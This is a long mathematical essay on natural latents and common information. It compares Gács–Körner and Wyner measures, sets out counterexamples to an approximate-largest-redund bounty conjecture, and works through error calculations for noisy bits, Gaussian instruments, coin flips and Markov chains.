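The same thing happens whenever a table has no zeros. Every value of X1 then has a line to every value of X2, so there is only one component, and independence within it is the same as independence overall. A distribution with no zeros therefore has an exact natural latent only if X1 and X2 are independent, in which case a constant is a natural latent.

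Wentworth and Lorell ran into this while trying to explain why natural latents in physics so often go with maximum-entropy distributions, which fit certain averages and assume as little else as possible. They wanted to use the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which turns statements about independence into a formula for the distribution. But the theorem requires every probability to be positive, and exact natural latents are trivial under that requirement. They called zeros "extremely load-bearing" in the exact case and expected probabilities near zero to play the same role in the approximate case. The leaky table fits this expectation, since each cell outside the blocks is 1/99 as likely as a cell inside them.

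Continuous measurements have the same problem. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) considers two instruments that measure one quantity with independent normal errors. No nonconstant variable is an exact function of each reading. For example, two thermometers in the same bath have no exact redund if their readings contain any such error, however small.

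### Gács–Körner and Wyner common information

About fifty years before anyone defined natural latents, information theorists developed two measures of what two variables have in common. Each measure corresponds to setting some of the natural latent errors to zero.

Péter Gács and János Körner introduced the older measure in 1973. Their common information is the largest entropy of any variable that is a function of X1 and also a function of X2. By the argument above, that variable is the component label, so the measure equals H(C). *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) calls C the "common part" of the two variables. If one person sees X1, another sees X2, and they must produce the same random bits without communicating, H(C) is the number of bits per observation they can agree on.

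Wyner (1975), in *The common information of two dependent random variables*, started from mediation instead. His measure is the smallest value of I(Λ;X1,X2) over all latents Λ that make X1 and X2 conditionally independent. Suppose one machine generates X1 and another generates X2, each using its own randomness plus a common random string. Wyner's measure is the minimum number of common bits per pair they need to approximate the right joint distribution over long sequences.

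Gray and Wyner studied a communication problem that shows how the two measures differ. A sender describes X1 to one receiver and X2 to another, using a common message that both receive and a private message for each. Wyner's measure is the length of the shortest common message possible when the three messages together are no longer than H(X1,X2). The Gács–Körner measure is the length of the longest common message possible when neither receiver gets more bits than the entropy of its variable. In the example with the green and purple lines, sending the green lines to both receivers and the purple lines separately achieves both lengths, so the two measures are equal.

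**Comparison with mutual information.** The Gács–Körner measure is never larger than the mutual information, and Wyner's is never smaller. The reason for the first inequality is that C is a function of both observables, so

I(X1;X2) = H(C) + I(X1;X2|C)

The shortfall, I(X1;X2|C), is the mediation error of the component label C. No exact redund has a smaller mediation error, because every exact redund contains at most the information in C.

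For Wyner's measure, take any exact mediator Λ. Expanding I(X1;X2,Λ) in both orders gives I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1) − I(X1;X2). Adding the other redundancy error, I(Λ;X2|X1), to both sides then gives

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2)

The left side is the total stochastic error of Λ, since Λ has zero mediation error. So Wyner's measure exceeds the mutual information by the smallest total stochastic error an exact mediator can have. The post *two classical answers to what do two variables share* makes the same connection between the older measures and the natural latent conditions.

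Yu and Tan give Wyner's formula for a noisy copy of a fair bit. If X2 differs from X1 with probability q, Wyner's measure is 1 + h(q) − 2h(a), where a = (1 − √(1 − 2q))/2 and h(x) = −x log2 x − (1 − x) log2(1 − x). With q = 0.01, the formula also applies to the leaky table, because replacing each value with its block label loses no information about the other observable. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that such reductions leave both measures unchanged.

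| Distribution | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 table with separate blocks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4×4 table with a leak of 0.01 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Noisy copy with q = 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

For the noisy copy with q = 0.1, the gap between the last two columns is 0.342 bits, lower than the 0.377 bits of the best latent in the earlier table. The latent that achieves this gap is almost the same as that one. It is a coin toss when the two bits differ, and when they agree it takes their common value except with probability 0.003. This extra noise makes the mediation exact. By the deterministic standard, though, the latent's total error is 0.596 bits, which is worse than the 0.469 bits for copying X1.

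The Gács–Körner common information, the mutual information and Wyner's common information are all equal exactly when C mediates between X1 and X2, which is the criterion for an exact natural latent. All three are equal if either common information equals the mutual information. If the Gács–Körner common information does, C has zero mediation error. If Wyner's does, some exact mediator has zero redundancy error, so it is a natural latent and the criterion holds. Ahlswede and Körner proved that either equality implies the other, and called this "somewhat surprising".

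Ahlswede and Körner also objected to the name of Wyner's measure. Wyner thought he had found the right notion of common information, partly because the Gács–Körner measure ignores so much of the distribution. They replied that what two variables have in common should not exceed their mutual information, and proposed the name "indecomposable entropy". They thought it was meaningless to ask which notion was right, because each applies to a different coding problem. When an exact natural latent exists, the measures are equal. Otherwise, "what the two variables share" is ambiguous, and in the leaky table the values range from 0 to 0.99 bits.

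### Real data

Real measurements rarely have verifiable exact zeros. Suppose the two people with the green and purple lines occasionally miscopy a line. If any set of green lines can turn into any other through such mistakes, all the components merge and the exact redund disappears, however rare the mistakes are. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) points out more generally that the Gács–Körner measure is zero for a connected graph, even if removing a few improbable edges would split it into many large components.

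This makes the measure discontinuous. A change of 0.01 in the 4×4 table took it from 1 bit to 0, and a change of one in a billion would have done the same. Wyner's measure fell only from 1 to 0.990 bits, and *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* shows that it is continuous for all distributions. Its excess over the mutual information is therefore a more useful guide, because a small excess means that a stochastic natural latent with a small error exists. But Wyner's measure is hard to calculate for most distributions, as Yu and Tan point out.

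Finite samples can mislead. In 100 draws from the leaky table, there is a 37% chance of seeing no pair from outside the blocks, in which case the data look as though an exact natural latent exists. The problem is worse when the observables have many values. If a sample contains 1,000 pairs of photographs and no photograph repeats, its graph consists of 1,000 separate lines. The component label then just numbers the pairs, so it has zero error and carries almost 10 bits, even if somebody paired the photographs at random.

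Later researchers have relaxed the definitions to avoid these problems. Yu and Tan describe a version that allows a latent drawn from X1 to have up to δ bits of uncertainty given X2, and measures the most information about X1 that such a latent can carry. For the leaky table, δ = 0.081 is enough to admit the block label, so this maximum rises from 0 to at least 1 bit. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, define a relaxed measure by optimising over a chosen family of functions, which lets them estimate it from samples.

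The exact case suggests looking in data for groups of values that almost never occur with values from other groups, with little dependence left inside each group. Nearly every realistic distribution has a connected graph, so a connected graph is no evidence against an approximate natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell use the exact case only to build intuition, and expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate.

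The proof that an exact stochastic latent implies an exact deterministic one also does not settle the approximate case. For any single finite table, the best deterministic error is at most some fixed multiple of the best stochastic error. Either both are zero, or the stochastic error is above some positive number, by Csirmaz's result, and the deterministic error is at most I(X1;X2). For the noisy copy with q = 0.1, the weak bound puts the stochastic error at 0.004 bits or more, and the copy latent has an error of 0.469 bits, so the multiple is at most roughly a hundred. But the exact argument allows the multiple to grow without limit as the tables change, and a useful theorem needs one constant that works for all tables.

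## Counterexamples to approximate existence

The constant latent and the copies of X1 and X2 are available for every pair of observables, so some deterministic latent always has a total error of at most

min{I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)}

The first two quantities add up to H(X1), so the smaller is at most half of H(X1). Any two binary observables therefore have a deterministic natural latent with an error of at most half a bit, though this may be the constant latent. So an error in bits means little until one compares it with the mutual information, which is the constant latent's error.

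### Strings that share k bits

Harwood and Gillen hoped to use this bound to prove that stochastic natural latents imply deterministic ones. The proof would be complete if every stochastic latent had a total error of at least some fixed fraction of the minimum above, because the constant or one of the copies would then always have a total error within a constant factor of the best stochastic latent's.

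A commenter on their post found an obstacle. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k fair coin flips, with the first k flips the same in both strings and the rest independent. The shared flips are an exact deterministic natural latent. But I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1) are all k bits, so increasing k can make the constant and the copies worse than the best latent by any amount. With k = 1, this is the 4×4 table with separate blocks.

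We can improve the three latents by replacing the constant with the component label C, which has error I(X1;X2|C), and by merging values before copying each variable. Values of X1 are merged if they imply the same distribution over X2, and values of X2 are merged if they imply the same distribution over X1. In the example, the merged copies drop the unshared flips, and all three improved latents have zero error.

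*Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2012) proves that if two of the three stochastic errors are zero, no latent can make the third smaller than the improved latents do. The paper is about cryptography, and the "region of tension" it studies consists of the triples of stochastic errors that latents can achieve, together with all larger triples.

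Even the improved latents can be far from the best. Suppose X1 consists of two fair bits, and X2 contains a noisy copy of each, one with q = 0.01 and the other with q = 1/3. The component label is constant and has an error of 1.001 bits, and copying all of X1 or all of X2 gives an error of 0.999 bits. Copying only the more reliable bit gives an error of 0.163 bits. When observables have many parts, a good latent may have to keep some and ignore others, so checking a short list of standard latents is not enough to determine whether a good one exists.

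### The noisy copy of a fair bit

For a single noisy bit, it is enough to consider the constant latent and the copies of the observables. A latent that is a function of the observables sorts the four outcomes into groups. In the ring 00, 01, 11, 10, neighbouring outcomes share a value of X1 or X2. Given the shared value, one neighbour has probability 1 − q and the other q.

If the latent puts two neighbours in different groups, someone who knows only their shared value has h(q) bits of uncertainty about the latent. That value occurs half the time, so the split adds h(q)/2 to the redundancy errors. Dividing a ring into groups requires at least two cuts, so every nonconstant latent has a total error of at least h(q). A copy of X1 has exactly this error, and the best possible total is

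min{1 − h(q), h(q)}

This argument covers latents with no randomness of their own. Harwood and Gillen also searched numerically over random rules and found that the best deterministic scores for this example followed the same curve.

| q | Constant latent | Copy of X1 | Best error as a share of the mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.081 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 40% |
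| 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 100% |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.722 | 100% |
| 1/3 | 0.082 | 0.918 | 100% |

The lowest achievable error peaks at 0.5 bits near q = 0.11. Above that noise level, a constant latent is best, and the error falls only because the variables become less dependent.

The top and bottom rows have almost the same best error, about 0.08 bits. The latent that achieves this error carries one full bit and accounts for all of the dependence at q = 0.01, but carries no information at q = 1/3. A theorem that guaranteed only a natural latent with error below 0.1 bits would be true in both cases, but would be informative about shared concepts only at q = 0.01.

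The bottom row is also the earlier example of two flips of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The probability of two heads is the average of the squared bias, which is 1/3, and by symmetry the probability of two tails is also 1/3.

The bias, which most people would choose as the natural latent here, mediates perfectly, but each flip adds 0.197 bits of information about it to what the other flip gives. The total stochastic error is therefore 0.394 bits, nearly five times that of the constant latent. The bias also does not come close to meeting the deterministic standard, because no finite number of flips determines its exact value. The next section covers long runs of flips, for which the results are different.

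Other stochastic latents don't help with two flips either. When q is at least 1/4, no small change to the constant latent reduces its total stochastic error. In numerical searches, Harwood and Gillen found that the constant latent was the best overall for the weaker half of the range of correlations, which includes this example.

Examples like these can't be too close to a table that has an exact natural latent. Suppose two tables differ by ε in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran showed that when one uses the same latent with the other table, each stochastic error rises by at most

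2h(ε) + ε log2 N

where N is the number of values of whichever observable has more. For the 4×4 table with a leak of 0.01, this guarantees errors of at most 0.182 bits each. The block label actually does better, with a total of 0.081. The guarantee weakens as N grows, and even for small tables it is proportional to h(ε) rather than ε, a difference that matters for redunds.

### Two instruments that almost agree

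In the noisy copy, the best error goes to zero as the noise does, but with two instruments measuring the same quantity, it does not go to zero even as their measurement errors get smaller and smaller.

Let X1 and X2 be normally distributed readings with correlation ρ. *Introduction gaussian natural latents* states that an exact redund for such a system is independent of the whole system unless the distribution is degenerate. So any useful latent must have some redundancy error. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* uses a result by Sula and Gastpar to work out the best trade-off between mediation and redundancy. If r is the correlation that remains between the readings once the latent is known, the trade-off simplifies to:

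- Mediation error: ½ log2[1/(1 − r²)]
- Each redundancy error: ½ log2[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)]

Setting r = 0 gives a perfect mediator, and r = ρ gives the constant latent. For ρ above 1/2, the total is smallest at r = 1/2. As ρ approaches 1, each of the three errors at that point approaches 0.208 bits, so the total approaches 0.623 bits rather than zero.

More precise instruments agree on more digits, but they always agree only partly on the last one, which a latent must either include or leave out. The mutual information grows without limit as precision increases. At ρ = 0.99, it is 2.83 bits, while the lowest total error is 0.615 bits. So no good natural latent exists here by the absolute standard, however precise the instruments, but one does exist by the relative standard, and it improves with precision.

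### Many independent pairs

Suppose Alice has n fair bits and Bob has a noisy copy of each, with independent noise. It was reasonable to hope that they could extract something reliable from long blocks of bits, since engineers use long blocks to send messages reliably through noisy channels.

Gács and Körner proved that the most information Alice and Bob can agree on, in bits per pair, is still H(C), the entropy of the component label for a single pair. This holds even if each can compute any function of their whole block and the chance of disagreement only has to vanish as n grows. Makarychev and Makarychev (2012), in *Chain Independence and Common Information*, gave a newer proof and stated the condition in terms of the table, which must split into blocks for the rate to be positive. The noisy copy has a single component, so its rate is zero.

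Alice and Bob can't reliably agree on one fair bit. Their best strategy is to both report their first bit, and they then agree with probability 1 − q for every n. If we write bits as +1 and −1, we can expand any two candidate functions as sums of products of individual bits. The noise multiplies the correlation between matching products of s bits by (1 − 2q)^s. The correlation between two functions that are each +1 and −1 equally often is therefore at most 1 − 2q, and reporting the first bit achieves this bound.

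The theorem applies most directly to latents with very small redundancy errors. To describe these errors, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran added a genie who sees both blocks and sends separate messages to Alice and Bob to help them agree. The bits per pair that the genie must send each of them equal the corresponding stochastic redundancy error, and the dependence that remains equals the mediation error. They proved that messages whose length grows more slowly than n don't raise the rate above H(C). So if the redundancy errors grow more slowly than n, the latent explains almost none of the dependence between noisy copies, so its mediation error is close to n times the mutual information of one pair.

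This still leaves room for latents that have a moderate amount of every error. To rule out an improvement there, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran have another result, which says that the achievable errors of independent pairs add up. Suppose X1 = (A1,A2) and X2 = (B1,B2), where the pair (A1,B1) is independent of the pair (A2,B2), and let Λ be any latent for all four variables. We can use Λ itself as a latent for the first pair and (Λ,A1,B1) as a latent for the second. By the chain rule,

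I(A1,A2;B1,B2|Λ) ≥ I(A1;B1|Λ) + I(A2;B2|Λ,A1,B1)

The redundancy errors satisfy inequalities of the same form, so the total error of Λ is at least the sum of the total errors of two single-pair latents. Combining the best latent for each pair achieves the smallest such sum. Repeating the argument shows that the minimum total stochastic error for n identical pairs is exactly n times the minimum for one. This minimum grows in proportion to n unless a single pair has an exact natural latent.

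For q = 0.1, the weak bound from Makarychev's inequality gives at least 0.004n bits. The true figure seems to be about 0.269n. The latent that achieves it treats each pair separately. If the two bits differ, its value is a coin flip, and if they agree, it equals their common value except with probability 0.043. Harwood and Gillen's best latents for a single pair all had this form. The deterministic total can't be lower than the stochastic one, and copying X1 gives a total of 0.469n, so the best deterministic total also grows in proportion to n.

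The mutual information is 0.531n, so the best stochastic error is about half the mutual information for every n. Adding more pairs of this sort increases the absolute error and leaves the relative error unchanged, because each pair has its own source of dependence. Repeated observations of one underlying thing, such as many flips of the same coin, differ because they share one source of dependence.

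### The search for an approximate largest redund

Every finite table has an exact largest redund, the component label, even if the table has no natural latent. If every finite table also had a largest approximate redund, minds could still converge on it when the dependence had no good summary.

Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 in May 2025 for a proof, in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025). Take all the redunds Γ whose stochastic redundancy errors are at most ε. The conjecture was that for some small constant K, every pair of observables has a latent Ω that meets the following conditions:

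- Ω is itself a redund, with I(Ω;X1|X2) and I(Ω;X2|X1) at most Kε.
- Ω contains nearly all the information in every such Γ, so that I(Γ;X1,X2|Ω) is at most Kε.
- Ω is nearly a function of the observables, so that H(Ω|X1,X2) is at most Kε.

A K of 2 or 3 would have been good enough. The bounds had to hold for large ε as well as small.

A proof would also have won a second $500, because it would have shown that stochastic natural latents imply deterministic ones. Suppose Λ is a stochastic natural latent with errors of at most ε. Then

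I(X1;X2|Ω) ≤ I(X1;Λ|Ω) + I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Ω|X2)

Λ is a redund, so I(X1;Λ|Ω) is at most Kε, and Λ mediates, so I(X1;X2|Λ) is at most ε. H(Ω|X2) equals I(Ω;X1|X2) + H(Ω|X1,X2), which is at most 2Kε. Ω would therefore be a deterministic natural latent with mediation error at most (3K + 1)ε and redundancy errors at most 2Kε.

A copy of X2 is a better starting point for Ω than a bundle of all the redunds. The bundle works in the exact case, but with errors it can have far more entropy given the observables than any single redund has. The copy always meets the last two conditions, because it adds no randomness and lacks only I(Γ;X1|X2) of the information about a redund Γ, which is at most ε by definition. The only problem is that X1 may not determine the copy. The remaining question is whether one can always discard enough of X2 to fix this without losing some redund.

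### Ruthenis's objection

In a comment on the bounty post, Thane Ruthenis proposed a counterexample built from what he called "toxic" shared information, meaning shared bits that can't be separated from unshared ones. In his example, the noisy copy, the part of X1 that X2 also has can't be extracted, so a latent that keeps the shared information must also keep some private noise.

Now take n independent noisy copies and let ε = h(q). Each bit of X1 is a redund with error exactly ε, so Ω has to contain nearly all of them. Ruthenis expected the private noise to accumulate and the redundancy errors of Ω to grow with n while ε stayed fixed.

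He pointed out himself that the argument has a gap. Ω might be able to reduce its private noise while losing almost no shared information, and do so more efficiently as n grew. He thought this very unlikely but didn't disprove it.

By the additivity argument, the redundancy errors of Ω are at least the sum of the errors of n latents, one per copy. The latent for copy j consists of Ω and all the earlier copies, and it must nearly determine bit j of X1 because Ω does. Each is a latent for a single noisy bit, so its errors can't shrink as n grows.

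The cost is positive because of the cases where bit j is 0 in X1 and 1 in X2, which have probability q/2. For the redundancy errors to be small, the latent's distribution in these cases must be close to both its usual distribution when bit j is 0 in X1 and its usual distribution when bit j is 1 in X2. If the latent nearly reveals the bit, these two distributions are very different, so it can't match both.

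With q = 0.01 and K = 3, the two redundancy errors add up to at least 0.0118 bits per copy, or 0.59 bits for fifty copies. The conjecture allows a total of at most 6ε, or 0.485 bits, so it fails for K = 3. Choosing a smaller q and then a larger n rules out a larger K.

This argument needs the noise to be small. With q = 0.1 and K = 3, Ω could miss up to 1.41 bits of information about each redund under the conjecture. The redunds used here are individual bits of X1, which contain only 1 bit each, so they would not constrain Ω.

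Completed this way, the objection rules out any bound that depends only on ε, not just bounds proportional to ε, as long as the bound requires Ω to miss less than 1 bit about each redund when ε is small. This is because the errors grow with n while ε stays the same.

In an everyday example of the problem, two people who agree on each of fifty independent yes-or-no judgements 99% of the time agree on all fifty only about 61% of the time. Although each judgement is a decent shared concept by itself, the full list is much less reliably shared.

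### A string that is sometimes erased

In 2026, Grisha Pochuev gave another counterexample. X1 is a string S of n fair coin flips. X2 equals S with probability 1 − ε and is blank otherwise.

Each bit of the string is a redund with error ε, because X1 always determines it and X2 determines it unless an erasure occurs. Suppose some Ω meets the conjecture's conditions with constant K. A contradiction follows in four steps.

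1. Ω can miss at most Kε bits about each bit of the string. Someone who guesses a given bit from Ω is therefore wrong with probability at most Kε/2.
2. After an erasure, X2 gives no information about the string. The condition on I(Ω;X1|X2) then means that Ω reveals at most K bits about the whole string in such cases. If n is large, there is some bit about which Ω reveals almost nothing after an erasure, so guesses of that bit are wrong nearly half the time.
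3. The condition on I(Ω;X2|X1) limits how much the distribution of Ω can change after an erasure. For a known string, its KL divergence from the usual distribution can be at most K bits on average.
4. An error rate that jumps from Kε/2 to nearly one half requires a divergence of about ½ log2[2/(Kε)] − 1 bits. This exceeds K when ε is small enough.

K = 3 fails for a string of 200 bits with an erasure probability of 0.001. Every K fails for some n and ε, so the example refutes all bounds proportional to ε. The argument doesn't use the condition that Ω be nearly a function of the observables, so the conjecture would still be false without that condition.

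The table compares three candidates for Ω in this case, with values in bits. With K = 3, the conjecture would allow 0.003 bits in each column.

| Candidate for Ω | I(Ω;X2\|X1) | I(Ω;X1\|X2) | Information missed about one bit of the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Copy of X2 | 0.0114 | 0 | 0.001 |

The copy of X2 comes close to keeping every error within a constant multiple of ε. The only error that exceeds such a bound is h(ε), the uncertainty about whether an erasure happened, which doesn't depend on the length of the string. As ε shrinks, the ratio h(ε)/ε grows without limit, but slowly, roughly like log2(1/ε). It is about 8 at ε = 0.01, 11 at 0.001 and 21 at one in a million.

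The erasure example doesn't refute a bound of order h(ε), so on its own it leaves open a slightly weaker conjecture that would have been nearly as useful in practice. The independent noisy copies refute that conjecture too, because each copy has its own chance of a mismatch and a single blank can't account for all of them.

The erased string still has a very good natural latent. The copy of X2 mediates exactly and has a total error of 0.0114 bits by either standard, while the mutual information is 199.8 bits. But no single latent can contain every ε-redund and also keep its errors of the same order as ε.

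The implication between the two bounty problems ran in only one direction, so these counterexamples don't show that a stochastic natural latent can exist without a deterministic one. Lorell's later computer-checked proof showed that it can't, without using a largest redund. The counterexamples also don't affect the uniqueness theorems, so a good natural latent still contains nearly everything in any other good redund. But when there is no good natural latent, there isn't always a largest approximate redund to use instead.

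Ruthenis suggested changing the standard instead, by allowing a latent more private information if it carries more shared information. For n noisy copies with q = 0.01, a copy of X1 has an error of 0.081n bits and shares 0.919n bits with X2, so the ratio of error to shared information is the same as for a single bit. He also guessed that the conjecture might hold for observables with a sparse, hierarchical structure, which he thought the physical world tends to have. He didn't prove either version. Before finding the counterexample, he had proposed testing the original conjecture numerically by generating many sets of variables, training a function to carry as much information as possible within a limit on its redundancy errors, and checking whether it contains the redunds that other trained functions find.

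## Coins, gases and other systems expected to have natural latents

Natural latents look more promising where one hidden quantity affects many observations. Wentworth and Lorell give three examples: a gas with a single temperature, a die with an unknown bias, and a Markov chain with a slowly changing part. They argue for all three in words, in a part of their paper they say contains "no formalism". The only error they calculate is for a redund, not a natural latent, in the case of a coin flipped in two batches. The formula behind that calculation is enough to work out the other errors.

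### Two chunks of gas

In a closed container of gas at equilibrium, temperature is the candidate latent for two small chunks of gas some distance apart. X1 is the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk, and X2 is the same for the other. The argument for redundancy is that either chunk contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature. The argument for mediation is that, given the temperature, X1 should reveal almost nothing about X2, and vice versa.

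Mediation in a gas depends on chaos, as Wentworth explains in *The Plan − 2025 Update*. Each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so the uncertainty grows exponentially until the observer knows only the quantities that the motion can't change: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Because this limit comes from the gas, it applies to a superintelligence or an alien as much as to a human.

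In their 2023 post, Wentworth and Lorell used pressure and temperature together as the latent. They also gave examples of latents that satisfy only one of the conditions. Whether the temperature is above 50°C is a redund, because either chunk reveals it, but it leaves out most of what the chunks have in common. The trajectory of all the gas between the chunks is a mediator, but it contains far too much information.

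The argument is convincing as physics, but it does not quantify any errors in bits. It also holds only if the chunks are far enough apart, since neighbouring molecules have recently collided.

### A slow switch and a fast dial

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. Wentworth and Lorell consider a chain whose state, over T steps, splits into a part that almost certainly stays the same and a part that gets thoroughly scrambled. X1 is the initial state and X2 is the state T steps later. The conserved part can be determined from either state, and the two states are otherwise independent, so the conserved part should be a natural latent.

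They give no numbers, but the errors are easy to calculate for a small example. Suppose the state consists of a switch and a dial with 256 positions. At each step, the switch flips with probability one in a million, and the dial jumps to a random position with probability 1/2. All states are equally likely at the start. The table gives the errors, in bits, when the latent is the initial position of the switch.

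| Steps between X1 and X2 | Mutual information | Mediation error | Redundancy error given X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.02 | 3.02 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.987 |

After one step, the dial often hasn't moved, so the switch accounts for only a quarter of the dependence. After a million steps, the switch has had time to flip, and a constant latent would be better. The switch is a good natural latent only between these extremes. It is then a noisy copy of a fair bit with a very small q, so this example works for a reason covered in the earlier sections.

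The same chain therefore has a good natural latent at one spacing but not at another, so two agents who observe it at different intervals could reasonably form different concepts.

### Grouping the rolls of a die

The bias of a die satisfies weak redundancy, but Wentworth and Lorell point out that their error bound is poor for 1,000 separate rolls. Each roll adds its own error, even if it is tiny, so the bound grows with the number of observables.

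Grouping the rolls into two halves leaves only two redundancy errors to add up, which is expected to give much better bounds in general.

Grouping doesn't always help, because it makes each error larger. If a coin replaces the die and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, each of 1,000 flips adds about 0.00072 bits of information about the bias to what the other 999 give, or 0.72 bits in total. When the flips are grouped into two halves, each half adds 0.497 bits to what the other gives, or 0.995 bits in total, so grouping is slightly worse by this measure.

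Grouping helps much more when each observable has to determine the latent by itself. Suppose the latent is whether the coin favours heads. A single flip leaves 0.81 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about it, while a batch of 500 flips leaves only 0.06 bits. Batches can therefore satisfy the strong and deterministic conditions even though single flips can't.

### Two batches of 1,000 flips

In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and records the median, then does the same again. The median is 1 if at least half of the flips are heads and 0 otherwise. The prior on the coin's bias is again uniform.

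Let N1 and N2 be the numbers of heads in the two batches, and let n = 1,000. Their joint distribution is

P(N1,N2) = C(n,N1) C(n,N2) / [(2n + 1) C(2n, N1 + N2)]

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In other words, the total number of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2,000, and those heads are spread at random over the 2,000 flips.

Wentworth and Lorell use this distribution to calculate that someone who has seen the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. They check this with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the two medians are likely to disagree only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then about 1 bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits.

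The bias is an exact mediator and the median is a redund, so by the theorem the bias must determine the median to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately tightens this to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits, so the bound isn't far off.

The median is an excellent redund, but that doesn't make it a natural latent. It carries 1 bit, and the batches share much more information than that. The order of the flips within a batch is irrelevant to the other batch, so I(X1;X2) equals I(N1;N2). Wentworth and Lorell don't calculate this mutual information, but their formula gives 3.88 bits. Conditioning on the median leaves 2.94 bits of dependence between the batches.

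The exact bias, the obvious candidate, does better. Its mediation error is exactly zero, as with two single flips. One batch gives 4.381 bits of information about the bias, and both batches together give 4.880 bits. The difference, 0.499 bits, is the stochastic redundancy error on each side, and the total error is 0.997 bits. The bias still fails completely by the deterministic standard.

More flips don't reduce the redundancy error. A second batch of the same size halves the variance of an estimate of the bias, and halving a variance is worth ½ log2 2 = 0.5 bits, however small the variance already was. Meanwhile, the information that the batches share keeps growing:

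| Flips per batch | Shared information | Redundancy error on each side | Total error as a share of shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.489 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 0.499 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 5.54 | 0.500 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.86 | 0.500 | 11% |

The shared information is close to ½ log2(0.216n), so each extra bit requires four times as many flips. It takes about five million flips per batch for the total error to fall below a tenth of the shared information. (With one flip per batch, the bias is worse than a constant.)

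So the bias of a coin never becomes a good natural latent in absolute terms, but it slowly becomes one relative to the shared information. This matches the case of the two almost identical instruments in the previous section, because a batch of flips is in effect an instrument for measuring the bias.

### Rounding the bias

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* makes the more careful claim that, with two batches of 1,000 die rolls, each batch determines the bias only "to reasonable precision". For the coin, we can work out what precision is reasonable.

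Let Λ be the number of heads in the first batch, rounded by cutting the possible counts into k ranges of equal size. X1 determines Λ, so one redundancy error is zero and the other is H(Λ|X2). The mediation error is the shared information minus whatever Λ reveals about X2:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1;X2) − H(Λ) + H(Λ|X2)

Adding the redundancy error gives a total of I(X1;X2) − H(Λ) + 2H(Λ|X2). The results for 1,000 flips per batch are as follows, in bits:

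| Number of ranges | Entropy of Λ | Mediation error | Redundancy error given X2 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.88 | 0 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.94 | 0.06 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.04 | 0.16 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.23 | 0.35 | 1.58 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.24 | 1.36 | 1.60 |

With one range, the latent is constant, and with two ranges, it is Carol's median. At the other extreme, using the exact head count as the latent gives a total error of 6.08 bits.

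With few ranges, the second batch almost always shows which range the first batch fell in, but the range carries little information. With many ranges, the latent accounts for nearly all the dependence, but the second batch often points to a neighbouring range. Doubling the number of ranges adds 1 bit to H(Λ), so it helps as long as it adds less than half a bit to H(Λ|X2). Going from 8 to 16 ranges meets this condition because it adds 0.37 bits to H(Λ|X2), but going from 16 to 32 adds 0.64 bits, which is too much.

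*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* describes this trade-off in general. If Λ is a function of the observables, both the mediation error and the sum of the redundancy errors can be written in terms of H(Λ) and the sum I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ). For a fixed H(Λ), increasing I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ) lowers both. That leaves H(Λ) to be chosen, which for the coin means choosing the number of ranges. The post suggests that maximising the sum may also be an easier way to search for natural latents on a computer than using the conditions directly.

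The lowest total error for the coin doesn't go to zero as the batches grow. With 100,000 flips per batch, the shared information is 7.2 bits and there is room for 160 ranges, but the total error is still about 1.3 bits. The ranges have to be a few times wider than the typical disagreement between the batches, and some true biases always fall near a boundary.

For 16 ranges, the uniqueness theorem still limits how much any other deterministic latent with an equally small error can differ from this one. The limit is 2.64 bits, counting the uncertainty in both directions, whereas two latents of about 4 bits each could otherwise differ by 8 bits. But this limit is far from guaranteeing that two agents have the same concept.

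### Dice, gases and models with many parameters

The half bit comes from the coin having one unknown number. A system with K unknown numbers has about K/2 bits of redundancy error on each side, provided the batches are long enough to estimate all of them. A six-sided die has five unknown numbers, because its six probabilities add up to 1. For two batches of 1,000 rolls and a uniform prior, the shared information is about 15 bits and the exact bias has a total error of about 5 bits. This error is a slightly larger fraction of the shared information than it is for the coin.

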